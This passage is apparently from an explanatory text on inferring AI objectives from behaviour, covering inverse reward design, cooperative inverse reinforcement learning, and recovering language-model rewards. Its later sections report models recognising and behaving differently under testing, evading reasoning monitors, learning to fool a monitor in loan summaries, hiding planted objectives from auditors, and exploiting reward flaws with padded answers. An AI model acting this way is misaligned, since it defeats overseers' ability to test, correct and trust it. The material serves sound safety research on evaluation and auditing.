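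The noisy comparisons narrow down a person's rewards more than the error-free ones because how often she makes mistakes depends on how strong her preference is. With a noise level of 1, the person at breakfast would choose the muffin over the soup 88% of the time, but the muffin over the cake only 50.2% of the time. If she never made mistakes, we would learn only that she ranks the muffin first, the cake second and the soup third. That order also fits rewards of 1, −0.99 and −1. A robot with those rewards would turn down a guaranteed cake for a coin flip between a muffin and soup, a bad trade under her true rewards. The noisy comparisons have this advantage only if her mistakes follow the assumed rule exactly.

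The theorems don't cover corrections, such as pushing a robot's arm onto a better path. If we read a correction as a statement that the new path is better than the old one, it is a comparison and can't reveal more than comparisons do. It will often reveal less, because people can only correct toward paths they can think of and reach, and they rarely repeat a correction often enough to show how strongly they prefer the new path.

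A written reward function leaves nothing open if the machine takes it literally. Whether it describes what the writer wants is another matter.

Combining two kinds of evidence helps when each rules out reward functions that the other can't. In a single environment, unlimited demonstrations add no information to unlimited noisy comparisons of whole runs, because any change in reward that would not affect the comparisons would not affect the demonstrations either. Using both may still be useful when data is limited or the model of the person's mistakes is wrong.

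### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Designers usually have particular environments in mind and check that the reward works there, so the robot should trust the reward only to the extent that it was tested in those environments.

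In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the designer's true weights are w, the probability that she writes down a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × w · φ),

where φ lists the average features of the paths that a robot with the written reward would take in the training environment. A larger β means a more competent designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from the written reward to a probability distribution over w. One shortcut is to pretend that the designer gave β demonstrations with features φ and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

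Suppose the designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably on dirt rather than grass, and never thinks about lava. The training environment has no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on φ, and the robot learns nothing about that weight. If the robot started with a uniform distribution over lava weights between −10 and 10, it ends with the same distribution. A robot that maximizes the average reward over this distribution will give lava a weight of 0 and cross it to avoid a detour that lowers its reward by 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw several sets of weights from the distribution and plan for the worst of them. If one of those sets gives lava a weight near −10, the robot takes the detour.

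Inverse reward design was tested in simulated grids where lava covered 5% of the test environment and none of the training environment. Robots that used this method entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each cell. In another test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and a cautious robot using inverse reward design went to a cell where both sensors indicated the target. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. For the robots that used inverse reward design, planning with these labels made it harder to work out which rewards fit the training behavior and how uncertain to be about them.

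The same caution that keeps the robot off lava would also keep it away from a pot of gold that the designer hadn't mentioned. A plan's worst case also depends on what the plan is compared against. If we measure every plan against one particular plan, that plan always scores 0, and the robot will choose it unless some other plan is better under every set of weights it has drawn. The point of comparison therefore determines what the robot does when it is unsure. In the tests, comparing against the average features from training worked best, perhaps because the training and test environments were so similar.

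Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the true reward, or something close to it, is among those the robot considers.

### Choosing in order to inform

The person in these examples doesn't try to help the robot learn, but she does in *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so her best move may be one that she wouldn't make if she were alone.

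Suppose the person and the robot both know that the muffins will run out tomorrow and that the robot will order breakfast for the next ten days. If she orders a muffin today, the robot doesn't learn whether she prefers cake or soup. If it then picks one of them at random and sticks with it, her expected loss is 0.5 × 10 × 1.99, or 9.95. If she orders cake today instead, she loses only 0.01 and the robot learns that she prefers cake to soup. In the simulated navigation task in the 2016 paper, robots likewise learned more from paths the person chose to be instructive than from paths that were best for her.

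However, the robot has to know whether she is teaching. Assuming that she is lets her convey more with one choice, but if the assumption is wrong, the robot can draw conclusions that her choice doesn't support. For example, it may reason that she would have ordered cake if she had any preference between cake and soup, and so take her order of a muffin to mean that she doesn't care which of those two she gets.

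### Modeling what the evaluator believes

People who judge a machine's work may not know what it has done. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating the approval as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. If we know she thought the hand was holding the ball, we can conclude that she wants it to hold the ball.

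One approach describes each piece of behavior by a list of features and assumes that a person's values are a weight for each feature. The behavior's true value is the weighted sum of the features it has, while the person's score is the weighted sum of the features she believes it has. A learner that knows both lists can solve for the weights.

Suppose an evaluator gives working code 2 points and takes off 5 for a security hole. Two working programs each have a hole, but she notices only the first, so she scores them −3 and 2. A learner that assumes she sees everything has to fit a single score to both programs, because they have the same features. If it is given that working code is worth 2, the best fit is the average score of −0.5, which implies a penalty of 2.5 for a hole, half the true penalty. If she notices only one hole in ten, the inferred penalty falls to 0.5. A learner that is given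 which holes she noticed infers the correct penalty of 5 in both cases.

If the evaluator never notices any holes, her scores contain no information about the penalty. A learner that ignores her beliefs will estimate the penalty as zero, while one that models them will leave it undetermined. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly those changes to the weights that would affect the value of some real behavior but none of the evaluator's scores. It disappears if the features of every possible behavior are a weighted combination of the feature lists she believed she was seeing. This can hold even if she is wrong about many individual cases, as long as her beliefs cover enough different combinations of features.

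Someone has to know what she believes, because inferring her beliefs and her values from the same scores would bring back the problem of the unknown planner. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that a learner can use a broader model if that model can reproduce everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. The paper is theoretical, and its examples are small enough to solve by hand.

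### Ruling out some values in advance

Considering fewer possible rewards also reduces ambiguity. In an example from Lang and Forré, a child named Alice scores stories according to how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moralizing they contain. With four suitable stories, her scores determine the weight she gives each of these features. If there are only three stories and none of them is scary, her scores can't determine the weight for scariness.

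Suppose we assume that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa. Alice's three scores give her a weight of −1 for moral lessons, so her weight for scariness must be 1, and three stories are enough to infer her preferences. But her scores would be the same if she were terrified of scary stories. The learner would then recommend ghost stories to her and be unable to detect the mistake from the data.

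Some restrictions are easier to check than others. If the restricted class can't explain all the data, the learner knows that something is wrong. An earlier section showed that this can happen when the learner assumes that a reward depends only on the state. Alice's scores can't reveal a mistake in the restriction on her values, because that restriction only fills in a number that the scores leave free. Assumptions like this need outside evidence, such as a survey of other children.

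### Values that past choices never tested

There is a good case that a machine only needs to make good decisions, which doesn't require identifying anyone's values completely. Two rewards that lead to the same decisions are equally useful. Many of the remaining questions about people's values may not have answers, since people may have no settled preferences about things they have never had to choose between. When new choices come up, the machine can ask. Amin, Jiang and Singh's algorithm for repeated tasks makes only a limited number of mistakes, however many tasks there are, without having to identify the whole reward.

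This seems right for a machine that does a fixed job. But people want capable machines largely because they can do new things, and new abilities make old ambiguities matter. A farmer's choices can reveal how much she values her crops, but not how she feels about rain, since she can't control it. Suppose a machine could seed clouds, making her harvest worth 3 more but bringing 30 extra days of rain. She gains 3 if she doesn't mind rain but loses 3 if each extra rainy day is 0.2 worse for her than a dry one, and her past choices fit both possibilities.

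The machine could ask her about rain, and one answer might be enough. It only needs to know the parts of her reward that would change which plan is best. If every reward in the feasible set favors the same plan, it can go ahead without asking. This is much less demanding than identifying her whole reward, and it answers most of the objection.

Two difficulties remain. First, a powerful plan may change many things that the person has never controlled. If cloud seeding has 20 such side effects and she cares about each one separately, 20 questions may be enough, but if her view of each one could depend on the others, there are more than a million combinations to consider. Second, learning from mistakes is safe only when the mistakes are small or reversible.

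The system also has to detect what its training examples leave open. Soares imagines training a system on examples of happy people, rated highly, and of people suffering, rated poorly. Nobody thought to include machines that imitate happy people, so the system may conclude that such imitations are just as good. If it asks about everything the examples leave open, it might ask about wind patterns and differences in elevation first, and its programmers might lose interest before it asks whether people need brains. If it has no feature that separates people from imitations, all the rewards it considers will agree, and it won't ask about the difference at all.

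## Recovering the objectives of language models

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. If we treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, every possible text is a separate state. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts. A billion test prompts would cover one in 10⁴¹ of them.

Most of these contexts are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves too many. If only two tokens made sense at each point, there would be about 10³⁰¹ texts of 1,000 tokens. The sample bounds from an earlier section grow at least in proportion to the number of states, so no observer could meet them by treating each context separately.

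Language models are unusually easy to observe in one respect, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can calculate the exact probability of every token in a given context. The difficulty is with contexts nobody has tried, which are like the states that the agent never visits in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem. Behavior in other contexts doesn't constrain the rewards in these unless the observer assumes that similar contexts have similar rewards.

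### One free number per prompt

A soft-optimal agent's behavior leaves one free number for each state, which here means one for each context. Most of this freedom only moves reward around within an answer. Suppose that later rewards count as much as earlier ones and that every answer ends. The formula for the feasible rewards then gives the reward for adding a token to context s as

λ log π(token | s) + v(s) − v(s plus the token).

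When we add up these rewards over a whole answer y to a prompt x, every v cancels except the first and the last. The last is zero because nothing follows the end of the answer. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, so the total reward is

R(x, y) = λ log π(y | x) + v(x).

This leaves one free number per prompt, v(x), however long the answers are. We get the same formula by treating the whole answer as a single action with no next state.

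Developers usually start from an existing model, π₀, and adjust it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's comparisons scores each answer, and the developers subtract a penalty for moving away from π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy is then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

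where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. If we add any number c(x) to the reward of every answer to x, Z(x) changes by a factor of exp(c(x)/β) and the policy stays the same.

Suppose a user asks for feedback on an essay. The original model praises the essay half the time and criticizes it half the time, and the trained model praises it 88% of the time. If β is 1, the reward for praise must be 2 higher than the reward for criticism. Rewards of 2 and 0 fit, as do 0 and −2, or 102 and 100.

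The free number makes no difference while the model only chooses among answers to the prompt it has. It would matter if the model began to plan over a whole conversation, because it could then steer users toward the prompts with the highest rewards. Its answers to individual prompts don't show which prompts those are.

The rewards inferred from this formula also reflect only what training changed. If the original model had already praised the essay 88% of the time, the ratio would be 1 for both answers and the inferred rewards would be equal, even though the trained model would still praise the essay 88% of the time. An observer who used λ log π(y | x) instead would infer a higher reward for praise. How much of a model's behavior counts as its objective therefore depends on what the observer compares the model with.

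### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

Researchers can test a recovery method on a model they have trained with a known reward. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) did this early on with models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, trained to avoid toxic language. Bou, Patel and colleagues (*The Alignment Auditor*, 2025) used models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested helpfulness as well as toxicity. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (*IR³*, 2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter model and tried to recover five different reward models.

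| Work | Does it recover the known training reward? | Does it predict held-out behavior? | Does it show that the model has this goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Partly: it classifies 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly as toxic or non-toxic | Not tested directly | No |
| Bou and colleagues | Partly: it scores non-toxic text above toxic text 83% to 92% of the time | Partly: it ranks the trained model's answer above the original model's 75% to 77% of the time for toxicity and 73% for helpfulness | No |
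| Beigi and colleagues | Largely: the rank correlation with the true reward is 0.81 to 0.89 | Largely: a model trained on the recovered reward wins 46% to 49% of comparisons with the model it should match | No |

Joselowitz and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of the original model's internal representations to score non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic outputs from the original one. A learner trained only on pairs sorted this way will learn to recognize toxic language whatever the trained model's goal is, so its accuracy is weak evidence about that goal.

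They also found several rewards that worked about equally well. Of the 60 reward models they saved during training, they compared eight that had high accuracy. Some of these mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text, much like the robot's dock penalty and hall bonus. When they trained the smaller original model on a recovered reward, its rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. The larger model's rate fell only slightly, from 23.7% to 22.3% under a recovered reward and to 22.2% under the true reward.

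Bou and colleagues estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the model's internal representations, and they updated the weights in five rounds. For a model with a billion parameters, the resulting distribution was far narrower than one estimated in a single round, but it ranked pairs of answers no better (75.2% against 76.0%).

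The narrowing is also smaller than it seems. The measure is the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which fell from −196 to −897. That shrinks the volume of plausible rewards by a factor of about 10¹⁵². But if the features fill all 2,048 dimensions of this model's representations, the typical uncertainty about each weight falls by only 16%. As with the feasible sets of strictly optimal agents, a tiny share of a large space can still include very different rewards.

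Even so, the extra rounds made the inferred reward more useful for training. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as it did under the true reward. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward, which measures its uncertainty, distinguished the affected outputs from the others much better than a toxicity score did.

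Beigi and colleagues trained a neural network to pick out the trained model's answer from five answers to the same prompt, where the other four came from the original model. Adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't affect this comparison, so the training data can't determine that number. The researchers acknowledge that many rewards fit and say their method only needs one that explains the change in behavior.

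The paper's comparison shows that successful imitation reveals little about the reward. A model trained on the recovered reward won 48.1% of comparisons with the model it was meant to match, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the same answers without learning a separate reward, came closer, at 49.6%.

The separate reward is more useful for diagnosis. Beigi and colleagues broke it into features and looked for ones that were unusually active when a model exploited flaws in its reward. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behavior, so someone must already know which behavior to look for.

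None of these results shows that a model has the goal it was trained for. For any two models that give every answer a positive probability, the log ratio of those probabilities is a reward that exactly explains the difference between the models. A fitting reward would therefore exist even if neither model were pursuing a goal. The tests also count a method as successful when it recovers the training reward. By that standard, a method that reported the coin as the network's goal in CoinRun would succeed, even though the network ran past the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

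### Models that respond to signs of testing

A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what testers can conclude about such a model. Let h be the conversation so far, and let z be any information the model has that correlates with testing, such as the format of the prompt. The model's policy is then π(a | h, z).

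The theorem assumes that the testers see behavior in only a finite set of conversations, that the possible policies include some that respond to z, and that at least two hypotheses about the model's values predict the same behavior in every tested conversation but different behavior elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test based on those conversations can tell the two hypotheses apart. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*. It holds because both hypotheses give every tested conversation the same probability, so they also give every possible set of test results the same probability.

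The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a general proof that testing fails. If we had good reason to believe that a model generalizes in a particular way, we could exclude one of the two hypotheses, and the theorem wouldn't apply to them. A model's ability to respond to z makes the third assumption more plausible and means that more tests of the same recognizable kind may not help. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that this kind of ambiguity can occur in practice.

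The less a model can tell about whether it is being tested, the less its behavior can differ between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro shows that the total variation distance between its behavior in the two settings is at most √(2I), where I is the information its observations carry about which setting it is in. If the only clue is a yes/no signal that is right 60% of the time, I is 0.020, and no behavior can be more than 20 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. If the signal is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points.

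This bound covers average behavior and does not rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaved in one real conversation in a million would easily satisfy it, but would still misbehave about a thousand times in a billion conversations.

Recent models can often recognize tests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's safety testing, found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The model also mentioned that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, though Anthropic saw only modest effects on its behavior. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

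A model's output does not always show whether it has recognized a test. Anthropic also looked for this recognition in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests. The signs were clear in 7.6% of individual turns, and in 6.5% of turns they appeared only internally. Reading only the output would therefore have missed about six out of seven of the turns with clear signs.

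Testers with access to a model's internals can also inhibit its representations of being in a test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the model behaves the same way whether or not these representations are inhibited, its test results are better evidence of how it will behave in real use.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a single failure can rule out every hypothesis that predicts no failures. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change, which it had already discussed in an August risk report, to its uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Also in September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

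### When both beliefs and goals are uncertain

Even a false statement can be hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a prompt that casts a model as an agent guarding secret documents after a security breach. The president asks whether the documents are safe, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro says they are. The honesty test that includes this prompt would count the answer as a lie. But Gemini also described its posture and expression, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

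Gemini may have wanted to hide the breach from a president it believed was real, or it may have wanted to follow instructions and believed it was writing fiction. Its answer fits both explanations.

Smith and colleagues describe the general problem as a triangle of beliefs, goals and actions. If we know two, we can usually make a reasonable guess at the third. We can assume that animals have goals such as finding food and escaping predators, and then infer their beliefs from their actions. With language models, we see the actions but are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals. The program in an earlier section that predicted wet roads was a simple case, since its choices fit either a strong belief with one goal or a weaker belief with another.

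The usual remedy is to change one belief and see whether the behavior changes. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs to go out, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. This experiment is harder to run on a language model, because changing the prompt may change several beliefs at once or start a roleplay.

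Smith and colleagues found signs of both effects. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to talk out of this identity, so the prompt may have changed what it believed. In that case, "I am Qwen" would be a mistake rather than a lie. With the prompts from the honesty test, Gemini nearly always dropped its assigned character after one request to stop roleplaying.

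Their argument is strongest for short conversations, where a model can only talk. A model that writes code or uses other software can do things that contradict what it says, which gives an observer more evidence about its goals. But more complicated tasks also allow more explanations of the model's behavior. In one of their examples, developers trained a model to summarize loan applications and rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of criticizing applicants of some nationalities.

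### Audits for planted objectives

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting an objective in a model and asking someone else to find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this an *auditing game* and explains that researchers judge a tool by how much it helps the auditor. In an early example from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked several teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only send it prompts did not.

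In later work, access to internals alone looks less useful. *AuditBench* (2026) tests an AI agent with different sets of tools on 56 models with planted behaviors. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the answers, especially those that used other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools worked well on their own but didn't improve the agent's results, so finding useful information inside a model isn't enough if the auditor can't use it.

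How researchers plant a behavior affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. Models that were better trained not to confess were also harder to audit. An auditing tool's success rate therefore depends partly on which models it is tested on.

*How to train your model organism* (2026), which studies models with planted biases in a clinical setting, suggests that a model's own statements explain much of this variation. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor using only prompts and answers found it (correlation 0.79). Checks on how well the bias had taken hold also predicted how much the auditing tools revealed, including tools that examined the model's internals. Those internal tools may therefore help least with biases that rarely show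 in a model's writing, although auditors need them most for such biases.

It is unclear whether these results carry over to objectives that nobody planted, as *Would this change your answer?* points out. Researchers usually plant an objective with a narrow round of extra training, which may not produce the same kind of objective as ordinary training. Smith and colleagues add that researchers can't assume a model has absorbed what they tried to teach it. Training the model not to reveal the objective also removes some of the evidence that it learned the objective. Researchers can get around this by planting something that affects the model's other behavior. For example, a model can learn to believe that the user is a woman and never say so, but still base its advice on that belief.

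An auditor who examines a model's internals can also find its objective only if it has a recognizable form there. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's attack. The program may find each move by searching through possible continuations, without any component that represents discovered attacks. An opponent could then learn the pattern from the program's games, even though an auditor would not find it inside the program.
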